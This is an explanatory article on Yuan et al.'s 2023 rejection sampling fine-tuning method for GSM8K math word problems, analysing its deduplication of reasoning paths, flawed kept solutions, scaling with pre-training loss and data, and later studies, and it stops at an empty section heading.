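# Yuan et al. (2023) on scaling and rejection sampling fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning

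## The paper, its benchmark and its fine-tuning procedure

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on model-written solutions that passed an automatic check, including solutions the model wrote itself. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The eight researchers, at Alibaba DAMO Academy, studied what determines how well a language model solves school mathematics problems after training on worked solutions. They varied how good the model already was at predicting text, how many human-written solutions it trained on, and how many correct machine-written solutions they added. In their best-known result, the smallest model in the study solved 35.9% of test questions after training on human solutions alone, 41.7% when its own correct solutions were added, and 49.3% when solutions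 from several models were added.

Yuan and colleagues posted a first version of the paper on 3 August 2023 and a second on 13 September. The September update added details on the largest models, according to the notes in *gsm8k-ScRel*, the OFA-Sys repository that holds their code and data.

Researchers still use the method, but newer models have surpassed the 2023 scores. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, used it as their baseline, although one of the models they started from, no larger than the smallest in the 2023 study, already solved 95.2% of the same test. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, describe it as a common way to fine-tune for mathematics, but object that it discards everything a model could learn from wrong solutions. The abbreviation RFT also stands for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a different method, and the two get mixed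 up. For example, Swift's *Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, a guide for users of a training toolkit, lists the 2023 paper alongside DeepSeek-R1.

### GSM8K, the models and the measures

All the paper's accuracy figures come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed the problems and wrote a solution to each in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly with the four basic operations, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

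Each solution includes a machine-readable copy of every calculation in double angle brackets, such as <<12/60=0.2>> for the text "12/60 = 0.2". Cobbe and colleagues added these annotations so that a calculator could do the arithmetic while a model was writing. Yuan and colleagues used them to compare solutions.

The models are Meta's LLaMA, in sizes of 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, and its successor LLaMA 2, in sizes of 7B, 13B and 70B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model was pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Its average prediction error at the end of pre-training is the pre-training loss, and lower is better. A model that has only been pre-trained is a base model.

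Two common methods get a base model to solve math problems. In-context learning (ICL) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt, eight in most of the paper's results. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example questions with worked solutions. LLaMA-7B solves 11.0% of the GSM8K test questions with ICL and 35.9% after SFT on the full training set.

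"Accuracy" here means the share of test questions that a model gets right with one greedy answer, which it generates by choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step. Yuan et al. call this maj1@1. They also report maj1@100, for which the model generates 100 answers with some randomness and the most frequent final answer counts. Voting raises the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 48.7% but requires 100 times as many answers. Yuan et al. focus on maj1@1 because they consider repeated inference too expensive for online services. Other studies report pass@k, an even more lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

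### Two failed attempts and the earlier work

To improve a fine-tuned model without collecting more human data, Yuan and colleagues looked for ways to get more training data out of what they had. They say that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day, but that inventing varied and instructive ones is very hard.

Yuan et al. first tried machine-written questions. They had noticed that some wrong solutions are sensible solutions to a slightly different problem. In one case, a model read a 150% rise in a house's value as 15% and then reasoned consistently, so its reasoning would have been acceptable if the question had said 15%. They therefore trained a LLaMA model to produce a question from a solution, and used it to write questions to fit a fine-tuned model's solutions. Training on the generated pairs alone gave the lowest accuracy, and mixing them with the original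 data still gave lower accuracy than using the original data alone. When they read through cases, they found solutions that made no sense under any question, and questions that did not match their solutions.

Next they trained a model to revise answers. Each training example showed a question and a sampled solution, with the human solution as the target. With one sampled solution per question, accuracy rose from 35.90% to 36.09%, or two to three more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. Using more samples lowered accuracy. They suspected that sampled solutions were closer to the human solutions on training questions than on test questions, so the model practised on unrealistically easy revisions. When they chose the sample worded least like the human solution, the revising model beat the baseline at every number of samples they tried. They also split the training set into parts and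 sampled the solutions for each part from a model fine-tuned only on the other parts, but this did not help.

The successful method built on an existing idea. Zelikman and colleagues kept model-written solutions that ended in the right answer, retrained the model on them and repeated the process, giving the answer as a hint where the model had failed. In *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) sampled solutions during training and also used those that were right up to some step. In *Solving Math Word Problems via Cooperative Reasoning induced Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained two further models as verifiers, used them to steer a tree search over possible solutions, and filtered the output by their scores. Yuan and colleagues kept the shared idea of training a model on its own solutions with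 correct answers, but left out the loop, hints, partial credit, verifiers and search.

### How RFT builds its training set

The procedure starts with ordinary SFT. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the 7,473 training questions and their human solutions, going through the data three times. The SFT model then generated k = 100 new solutions to each training question, or 747,300 solutions per model. Following Cobbe and colleagues, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how far a model's output departs from its most probable wording, and at zero it does not depart at all.

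A filter evaluates the equations in each solution with Python and removes any solution that contains a false equation or whose final answer differs from the one in the dataset. For LLaMA-7B, an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question remain.

Most of these solutions repeat one another. To find the repeats, Yuan et al.'s script extracts the annotated equations from each solution, deletes the spaces and joins the equations in order into one string. Solutions count as the same reasoning path if and only if their strings are identical, regardless of wording. The equations 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 are therefore distinct, as are the sequence 1+2=3, 3+4=7 and the sequence 1+4=5, 2+5=7, which add the same three numbers in a different order. Yuan et al. chose this rule deliberately, arguing that a model should learn that such orders are interchangeable and that it can hardly learn this from one solution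 per problem.

The script keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations. It starts with the first to appear and replaces it with a later solution that has the same equations if the later one's wording differs more from the other solutions kept for that question, measured by the sum of the Levenshtein distances. (The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.) This rule is meant to produce varied wording and does not consider clarity or soundness. Because the script processes the samples one at a time, the result can depend on their order. For LLaMA-7B, 5.25 distinct paths per question remain of the 53.3.

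The kept solutions then join the original data. Let D be the original dataset of triples (qᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ), where qᵢ is a question, rᵢ its human solution and aᵢ the numerical answer, and let rᵢⱼ be the j-th kept solution to question i. The augmented dataset is

D′ = D ∪ {(qᵢ, rᵢⱼ, aᵢ)} for all i and j.

The augmented dataset adds more solutions to the original questions but no new questions. An average of 5.25 reasoning paths for each of the 7,473 questions gives about 39,200 examples. Adding the human solutions brings the total to about 46,700, close to the roughly 47,000 listed in the paper.

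Finally, Yuan et al. fine-tuned the base model on D′. They used the SFT model only to generate solutions and did not train it further. Zelikman and colleagues had also restarted from the original model in every round, to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. For the larger sets U13B and U33B, Yuan et al. pooled samples from several models before removing repeats.

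### Two worked examples

Yuan and colleagues show the solutions that RFT kept for two training questions. In the shorter question, a babysitter named Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and has worked 50 minutes. The answer is 10 dollars, and RFT kept five solutions that reach it.

| Path | Equations | What the solution does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/60 = 0.2; 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Finds the pay per minute and multiplies by the minutes |
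| 2 | 12/60 = 0.2; 50 × 0.2 = 10 | The same, with the factors of the product swapped |
| 3 | 50/60 = 0.8333; 12 × 0.8333 = 10 | Turns the minutes into a fraction of an hour and multiplies by the hourly pay |
| 4 | 12 × 50 / 60 = 10 | Does everything in one expression, multiplying before dividing |
| 5 | 12 × (50/60) = 10 | Does what Path 3 does, in one expression |

The five distinct paths use about two methods. Paths 1 and 2 find the rate per minute, while Paths 3 and 5 convert the minutes to a fraction of an hour. Path 4 could belong to either group, since its single line does not show which intermediate quantity was intended. The other differences are in the order of factors or how much arithmetic is on one line. Yuan et al. similarly describe the five as differing in the form of their equations and in whether they take one step or two.

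The example gives 12 times 0.8333 as 10, but the product is 9.9996, so the arithmetic check must allow for rounding. In Path 1 the model gives Weng's pay as 0.2 dollars "an hour" when it is 0.2 dollars a minute. The filter misses this because it does not check the words between the equations. Path 1 also adds no new calculation, since the human solution in the copy of GSM8K hosted on Hugging Face has exactly the same two equations. Apparently the script compares the sampled solutions with one another but not with the human one, which would also explain why the dataset sizes add up as they do.

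The longer question is about enrolment in a German class that starts with 8 students. Advertising attracts 8 more, "but a fourth of these dropped out within a day", and then 2 others leave. A rally increases enrolment by five times the number already in the class, 2 students drop out over scheduling conflicts, and 6 more enrol. Half the class later leaves, and half of those remaining graduate. The dataset's answer is that 19 are still enrolled, and RFT kept three reasoning paths for the question.

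| Event | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 students, then 8 more | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A fourth of the newcomers leave | 2 leave | 4 leave | 4 leave |
| 2 others leave | 12 remain | left out; 12 remain | 10 remain |
| Enrolment grows by five times itself | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| 2 leave over scheduling | 70 | 70 | left out |
| 6 more enrol | 76 | 76 | 66 |
| No event in the question | | | adds 10, making 76 |
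| Half leave | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Half of the rest graduate | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Path 1 is correct throughout. In Path 2, the model subtracts a fourth of all sixteen students instead of a fourth of the eight newcomers, and so removes 4 students instead of 2. It then omits the 2 others who leave. These mistakes cancel, so the count is again 12, and the remaining steps are correct. Path 3 begins with the same misreading but does subtract the 2 others, which leaves 10 students and, after the rally, 60. The model omits the scheduling conflicts, arrives at 66, and then adds 10 students without any basis in the question. The result is 76, which happens to be the correct figure at this point in the story.

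A lenient reading of "these" as everyone then enrolled, if applied consistently, gives 10, 60, 58, 64, 32 and finally 16, which the filter would have rejected. Paths 2 and 3 both seem to reach 19 by luck. Every equation in them is arithmetically correct, so they pass the Python check.

Two of the eight printed solutions contain faulty reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan et al.'s statement about the same examples that the kept solutions are "of similar quality to the reasoning demonstrations from human annotations". They discuss only the babysitting question, for which the statement is roughly fair, and do not comment on the German class question. They also do not report how many kept solutions contain faulty reasoning, and the printed examples cannot be used to estimate that number because Yuan et al. chose which questions to display. Cobbe et al. had already warned in 2021 that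 some solutions to these same problems reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

Removing duplicates may even give lucky solutions more weight than they had among the raw samples. Sound solutions to a question often share the same list of equations, and the script keeps only one solution for each list. A lucky solution is likely to have unusual equations and so be kept as a separate path. If a model writes the sound solution forty times and a lucky one once, each appears once in the training set.

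## How pre-training loss and the amount of training data relate to accuracy

### Pre-training loss as a guide to accuracy

Before turning to RFT, Yuan and colleagues looked for a property of the base model that would predict its accuracy on GSM8K. Parameter count can be a poor predictor. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which solved 34.0% of the test questions, while LLaMA-7B, one twenty-fifth of the size, solved 35.9%. Yuan and colleagues found that pre-training loss was a better predictor, and listed it for five models.

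| Model | Pre-training loss | ICL accuracy (%) | SFT accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.80 | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.75 | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.73 | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.68 | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.62 | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 |

Accuracy rises almost linearly as pre-training loss falls. For every 0.1 reduction in loss, least-squares lines through the five data points rise by 10.6 percentage points after SFT and 14.7 with ICL. Because the ICL line is steeper, fine-tuning tends to add less to better models. For LLaMA2-70B, which has no listed loss, it adds only 6.4 points. Yuan et al. suggest that better models have already learned more reasoning in pre-training, so they learn less from the worked solutions.

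LLaMA2-7B is the same size as LLaMA-7B, but its loss is 0.05 lower and its test accuracy after SFT is 5.7 points higher. LLaMA-13B is nearly twice as large as LLaMA2-7B, but its loss is only 0.02 lower and its accuracy only 1.4 points higher, which is about the standard error of a single score. Size is still informative, since SFT accuracy across the five models has a correlation of 0.89 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The correlation with loss is −0.995, but five models are too few to conclude much from the difference between the two correlations.

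Meta pre-trained LLaMA2-7B with about twice as much computation as LLaMA-7B and on a different corpus. Either change could have improved the model's mathematics in ways that the average loss doesn't measure, so comparing the two models doesn't show that the lower loss caused the higher accuracy either.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They took the losses from the developers' papers, and some of the numbers are estimates. The models they compared also had different corpora and tokenizers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model predicts. Loss is an average per piece, so it depends on how long the pieces are and how predictable the corpus is. For these reasons, they decided against a regression on the losses and did not fit a scaling law, a formula for predicting results at other scales. The slopes above therefore describe only the models in the table.

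The straight lines also cannot continue far, because the ICL line reaches zero accuracy at a loss of about 1.86, just above LLaMA-7B's, and the SFT line passes 100% at about 1.20. Yuan et al. thought the negative logarithm of accuracy was better in theory, but they used plain accuracy because its relation to loss looked linear.

### Later tests of the loss claim

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made losses comparable across models by using one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. They pre-trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had seen. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. This threshold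 can't be compared directly with the LLaMA losses because the corpus was different. Lower loss almost always meant higher GSM8K accuracy (rank correlation −0.975), but the relation was less linear (Pearson correlation −0.874). Du et al. did not fine-tune their models, so their results support only the ICL half of the claim.

Using a single corpus seems to matter a great deal. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance followed loss predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks. To compare models with different corpora, researchers have to measure loss on some common text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models pre-trained on the RedPajama corpus did better for their loss than models pre-trained on the C4 corpus when the common text was C4,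 but worse when it was program code. Yuan et al. did not use a common text; the losses they collected came from each developer's own corpus. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, still assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if the pre-training data are the same, a condition they take from Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

Researchers who did fine-tune their models found more exceptions. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned them all, and compared every pair. The variant with the lower perplexity performed better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than guessing. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rank models identically.) Performance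 with ICL was a better predictor, and the best version of this measure identified the better variant in 70% to 77% of pairs.

Two differences between the studies weaken this result as evidence against Yuan et al.'s claim. Zeng and colleagues tested commonsense and factual questions, not mathematics. They also trained many of their variants partly or wholly to fill gaps in a text, and perplexity probably undervalues such models because it measures only how well a model predicts the next token. This problem does not affect LLaMA, which was trained only on next-token prediction.

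Longer pre-training can lower a model's loss and still make it worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pre-training. The base model kept improving, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer et al. attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has been pre-trained, the more a parameter change of a given size damages its existing capabilities.

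Springer et al. did not find that longer pre-training made the fine-tuned 7B OLMo model worse, at up to 3 trillion tokens. In Yuan et al., LLaMA2-7B, which had twice the pre-training computation of LLaMA-7B, was clearly more accurate than LLaMA-7B after SFT. Springer et al. fine-tuned only tiny models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on GSM8K. For the 30-million-parameter models, with the best learning rate for each, longer pre-training eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of general web text, but not of GSM8K solutions.

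The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the final loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. Their 8B model finished with a higher loss (2.119) than the best model with a falling rate (1.992). Yet after supervised fine-tuning it scored higher on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, averaging 55.0 against 53.9.

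Yano and colleagues also tested ICL on GSM8K, again with eight examples. They used eight 8B models that had gone through an extra stage of training on selected data, before any SFT. The model with the lowest loss, 1.907, solved the most problems, 53.9%, but the model with the highest loss, 2.009, came second with 52.8%. The other six had losses between 1.964 and 1.991 and solved only 36.0% to 42.4%. Apart from the top model, loss predicted the ranking poorly, even though all eight models had the same size, architecture and data.

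Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, come closest to Yuan et al.'s setting, because they fine-tuned on worked solutions that included mathematics. They varied weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. A 1B model reached a loss of 2.609 with the usual value of 0.1. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 raised the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, but the models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Lower loss still tended to go with better results within their groups of models, which had at most ten models each.

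Chance also affects accuracy. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. After fine-tuning, models with losses within 5% of one another ranged in accuracy from 0.07 to 0.50 on cases unlike the fine-tuning examples. Most of the models did well on cases like the examples, and GSM8K's test questions closely resemble its training questions, so chance may matter less there.

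Springer et al. and Yano et al. attribute their exceptions to how easily parameter changes disturb a model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a related measure of sensitivity in fine-tuned models added no reliable information once the loss was known, which is a reason for caution about this explanation. Loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning was more useful. Its rank correlation with quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 among runs with the same base model, data and recipe.

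Most of these exceptions come from changes to the pre-training recipe, such as the objective, the learning rate or the weight decay. Yuan et al.'s five models came from one developer and covered a fivefold range of sizes. Loss is a reasonable guide to accuracy across such a range, but a poor basis for choosing between two models of similar size with slightly different losses. The later results also weaken Yuan et al.'s advice that lowering pre-training loss matters most. They gave this advice even though pre-training takes far more compute than RFT and loss mattered less in their own results once models trained on pooled solutions.

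### Doubling the human-written data

Yuan and colleagues next varied the number of human-written solutions. They fine-tuned seven models on random subsets of the GSM8K training set, from one thirty-second of it to all of it, and found a log-linear relation: accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the data double. In symbols,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂ n,

where n is the number of training examples, a is a constant and b is the gain per doubling. They considered the relation stable from one eighth of the set, or about 934 examples, upwards.

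| Model | 1/8 of the data | 1/4 | 1/2 | All | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17.9 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 21.8 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 19.5 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 43.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 33.4 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 39.3 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.0 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 |

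The gain from each doubling of the training data is only roughly constant. LLaMA-7B gained 4.8, 8.2 and 5.0 points from its three doublings, and LLaMA2-70B gained nothing from its first. Yuan et al. also conclude that better models benefit less from more data. The average gain per doubling falls steadily from LLaMA-13B to LLaMA2-70B, but the two 7B models gained less than LLaMA-13B even though they are weaker.

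These figures also depend on how long each model was trained. Three passes through one thirty-second of the data amount to only about six parameter updates, after which LLaMA-13B solved 0.0% of the test problems. Yuan et al. therefore tried two lengths for each subset, either three passes or enough passes to match the total amount of training in the full run, and reported the better test score. The full dataset had only one attempt, so this choice slightly favors the subsets and probably understates the gain from more data. With three passes throughout, LLaMA-7B's average gain is 6.5 points instead of 6.0. The length of training can also matter far more than a doubling of the data. On one eighth of the set, LLaMA2-70B solved 57.8% of the problems after three passes and 38.9% after twenty-four.

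Better models generally need more examples before SFT overtakes ICL. LLaMA-7B needed one sixteenth of the training set, about 470 examples, while LLaMA-65B needed half of it, about 3,700. LLaMA2-70B is again an exception and needed only one eighth.

### More questions or more answers per question

Doubling the human-written data doubles the number of questions, while RFT only adds reasoning paths for existing questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore predicted that doubling the reasoning paths would help less than doubling the training examples. They did not test this with new questions, but their figures allow a rough comparison. RFT on LLaMA-7B's own samples enlarged its training set by about 2.6 doublings and raised accuracy by 5.8 points, or 2.2 points per doubling, compared with 6.0 for human-written data. For LLaMA2-7B and the two 13B models, the gain per doubling was likewise about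 a third of the gain from human-written data.

The comparison favours the prediction but does not isolate the cause. The number of questions was doubled below 7,473 examples and the number of answers above it, where more questions might also have helped less. The added answers came from models, and some contain faulty reasoning.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared the two kinds of growth at a much larger scale. The researchers, at Nvidia, built seven datasets of mathematics and programming problems, with 36,000 examples in the smallest and 2.2 million in the largest. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote the solutions. They fine-tuned the same 7B base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on each dataset and fitted the equation

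z = a · log₂ x + b · log₂ y + c,

where x is the number of problems, y the number of responses per problem, and z the average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The estimates were a = 4.831 for problems and b = 2.635 for responses, and the equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation in accuracy.

Before fitting the equation, Liu and colleagues standardized both logarithms, rescaling each to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The coefficient 4.831 is therefore the rise in accuracy that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of problems, not the gain per doubling. Dividing it by that standard deviation, measured in doublings, gives the gain per doubling. Over the seven datasets, the number of problems grew about elevenfold and the number of responses per problem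 about sixfold, so one standard deviation probably covers more doublings for problems than for responses. The advantage of new problems per doubling is then probably smaller than the two coefficients suggest.

Seven data points are also few for an equation with three unknowns, so the close fit is weak evidence. The first four datasets have one response per problem, so only the other three can show the effect of additional responses. Those three suggest that additional responses can help considerably. For the final dataset, Liu et al. kept the number of problems about the same and added responses, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. They recommend adding responses when new problems become hard to find, and that difficulty was also Yuan et al.'s reason for developing RFT.

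## Whether distinct paths or simply more samples improve the model

The central claim of *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* is that RFT works because it adds distinct reasoning paths. Yuan and colleagues argue that sampling more solutions yields more distinct paths, that accuracy rises with the number of distinct paths, and that repeats of a path add little. They conclude that the number of distinct paths is the key factor and predicts accuracy better than the number of examples. But this conclusion also requires a comparison between training sets of equal size with different numbers of distinct paths, which the premises do not provide.

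### Sampling more solutions per question

Yuan and colleagues applied RFT to four models, drawing between 1 and 100 samples (k) per training question. For k = 100, they also trained on every correct sample, including repeats.

| Training set | Examples | Distinct paths per question (LLaMA-7B) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only (SFT) | 7,473 | 1 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
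| k = 1 | 12,000 | 1.17 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| k = 3 | 15,000 | 1.44 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| k = 6 | 18,000 | 1.74 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| k = 12 | 22,000 | 2.20 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| k = 25 | 28,000 | 2.93 | 40.9 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| k = 50 | 35,000 | 3.94 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| k = 100 | 47,000 | 5.25 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| k = 100, repeats kept | 400,000 | 5.25 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

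Each increase in k, the number of samples, yields more distinct paths for every model. (The average of 1.17 paths at k = 1 must include the human solution, since one sample can supply at most one path.) But the number of paths grows much more slowly than k, because a model mostly generates its most likely solutions and repeats them more often as it samples more. LLaMA-7B produced a new path for about every 7 extra samples between k = 1 and k = 3, and for about every 38 between k = 50 and k = 100.

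Accuracy shows diminishing returns too. Averaged over the four models, it rises from 42.6% after SFT to 47.0% at k = 12 and 48.3% at k = 100, so the first 12 samples bring more than three quarters of the gain. Yuan and colleagues say this is because doubling k does not double the number of paths, and new paths add no new questions. They expect further gains to be hard because finding more paths would take exponentially more samples, and each question has a limited number of paths.

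Some of this pattern may be sampling error. With 1,319 test questions, an accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1319), or about 1.4 percentage points here. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, two scores would have to differ by about 3.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. The models answered the same questions, so part of the error cancels. If one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, for example, the threshold falls to about 2.7 points. The actual fraction is unknown, and neither threshold accounts for variation between training runs.

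The gains from SFT to k = 100, between 4.8 and 6.1 points, exceed both thresholds for all four models. From k = 1 to k = 100, three models gained more than 3.8 points, but LLaMA2-13B gained only 2.7. No step between neighbouring values of k reaches 3.8 points. The sweep therefore shows that accuracy rises over the whole range, but not the exact shape of the increase. LLaMA-7B gained only 0.1 points from k = 12 to k = 100 while its distinct paths more than doubled, which chance could explain as easily as a real plateau.

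### Keeping the repeats

At k = 100, removing the repeats shrank the training set from about 400,000 examples to 47,000. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for LLaMA-7B and rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points for the other three models. None of these differences exceeds even the lower threshold, and they average about half a point in favour of removal. Yuan and colleagues fairly call the results similar and note that training on the smaller set takes much less time. The roughly 350,000 repeats brought no consistent benefit, which is the best evidence in the paper that the raw number of samples is a poor guide to accuracy.

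Less noticed results in an appendix complicate this. Yuan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on fractions of the set with repeats, from 1/32 to 1/2, but did not say what the fractions refer to. They are probably fractions of the examples, because if they were fractions of the questions, solutions to just 234 questions would have trained a better model (37.5%) than human solutions to all 7,473 (35.9%).

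On that reading, a random eighth of the set contains about as many correct samples as k = 12 produces, and so about as many distinct paths. The next table pairs each fraction with the corresponding set without repeats.

| Fraction of the set with repeats | Examples | Accuracy with repeats | Corresponding k | Examples without repeats | Accuracy without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 12,500 | 37.5 | 3 | 15,000 | 39.0 |
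| 1/16 | 25,000 | 38.3 | 6 | 18,000 | 39.5 |
| 1/8 | 50,000 | 41.1 | 12 | 22,000 | 41.6 |
| 1/4 | 100,000 | 41.2 | 25 | 28,000 | 40.9 |
| 1/2 | 200,000 | 43.9 | 50 | 35,000 | 40.7 |
| All | 400,000 | 43.6 | 100 | 47,000 | 41.7 |

LLaMA-7B scored 3.2 and 1.9 points higher with the repeats in the two largest sets. Their varied wording may have helped, or the model may have improved because three passes through a larger set mean more parameter updates. The other three models did slightly worse with the full set of repeats, so LLaMA-7B's advantage may also be due to chance.

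The same scores allow a rough comparison at equal size. The model scored 41.1% with one eighth of the set with repeats, about 50,000 examples, and 41.7% with the full set without repeats, about 47,000 examples. The second set had more than twice as many distinct paths per question, by the estimate above, but the difference in score is well within the error. At about 25,000 examples the gap in favour of variety is larger, with 38.3% for the set with repeats and 41.6% and 40.9% for the sets of 22,000 and 28,000 without them. At about 12,000 examples the scores are practically equal. These are single runs of one model, and they neither establish nor rule out a benefit from variety at a fixed size.

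The main sweep cannot settle the question either, because the training set grew from 12,000 to 47,000 examples as the number of distinct paths rose. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) make this point about the 2023 results in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. Removing repeats also changes the weight each question gets in training, which then depends on how many different lists of equations lead to its answer rather than on how often the model solves it. This probably favours questions with many steps.

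### Three solutions to 100 problems or one solution to 300

In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 300 examples, either 300 random problems with one solution each or 100 selected problems with three dissimilar solutions each. The examples came from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset with 16 long machine-written solutions to every mathematics problem. Across three benchmarks of hard problems, the two models did about equally well with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts (pass@16), the model trained on three solutions per problem scored 2.80 points higher on average. The largest gain, 4.99 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about one and a half of that benchmark's 30 problems.

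To choose the examples, Ju and colleagues needed a measure of how far two solutions differ. A language model first summarizes each solution in three to five steps, describing the method and leaving out the specific numbers. A second model turns every step into a vector, so that steps with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a shorter solution A with steps a₁ to aₘ and a longer solution B with steps bⱼ, the distance is

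D(A, B) = (1/m) · Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)).

The score is the average distance between each step of the shorter solution and its closest match in the longer one. It is therefore close to zero when the longer solution only spells out the shorter one in more detail.

Having several solutions was not enough by itself. Ju and colleagues tested the choice of problems and the choice of solutions separately on the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark.

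| Training set of 300 examples | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.26 | 77.43 |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.07 | 77.24 |
| 100 random problems, three dissimilar solutions each | 50.93 | 77.43 |
| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 49.81 | 78.36 |
| 100 selected problems, three dissimilar solutions each | 52.61 | 79.29 |

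Three random solutions per problem did no better than one. For pass@16, choosing problems with highly varied solutions helped more than choosing dissimilar solutions. For a single attempt, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues measured, choosing dissimilar solutions helped more, by 1.9 points on random problems and 2.8 on selected ones. All these differences are small. This level has only 134 problems, so 2.8 points is fewer than four problems. In this design, using more solutions per problem also means using fewer problems, whereas RFT keeps every question and adds solutions to it.

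A problem can have many solutions that all use the same strategy. Ju and colleagues used a language model to judge 1,600 problems with at least ten solutions each, and it found essentially one strategy for 58% of them. The exact figure is uncertain. In a separate test on 100 of these problems, their distance measure selected a pair of solutions with different strategies 53% of the time, according to another language-model judge. If 58% of the problems really had only one strategy, no method could succeed much more than 42% of the time. The two judges apparently applied different standards for what counts as a different strategy. The dataset also has no reference answers, so some of the solutions may be wrong.

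### Diverse and similar solutions from one model

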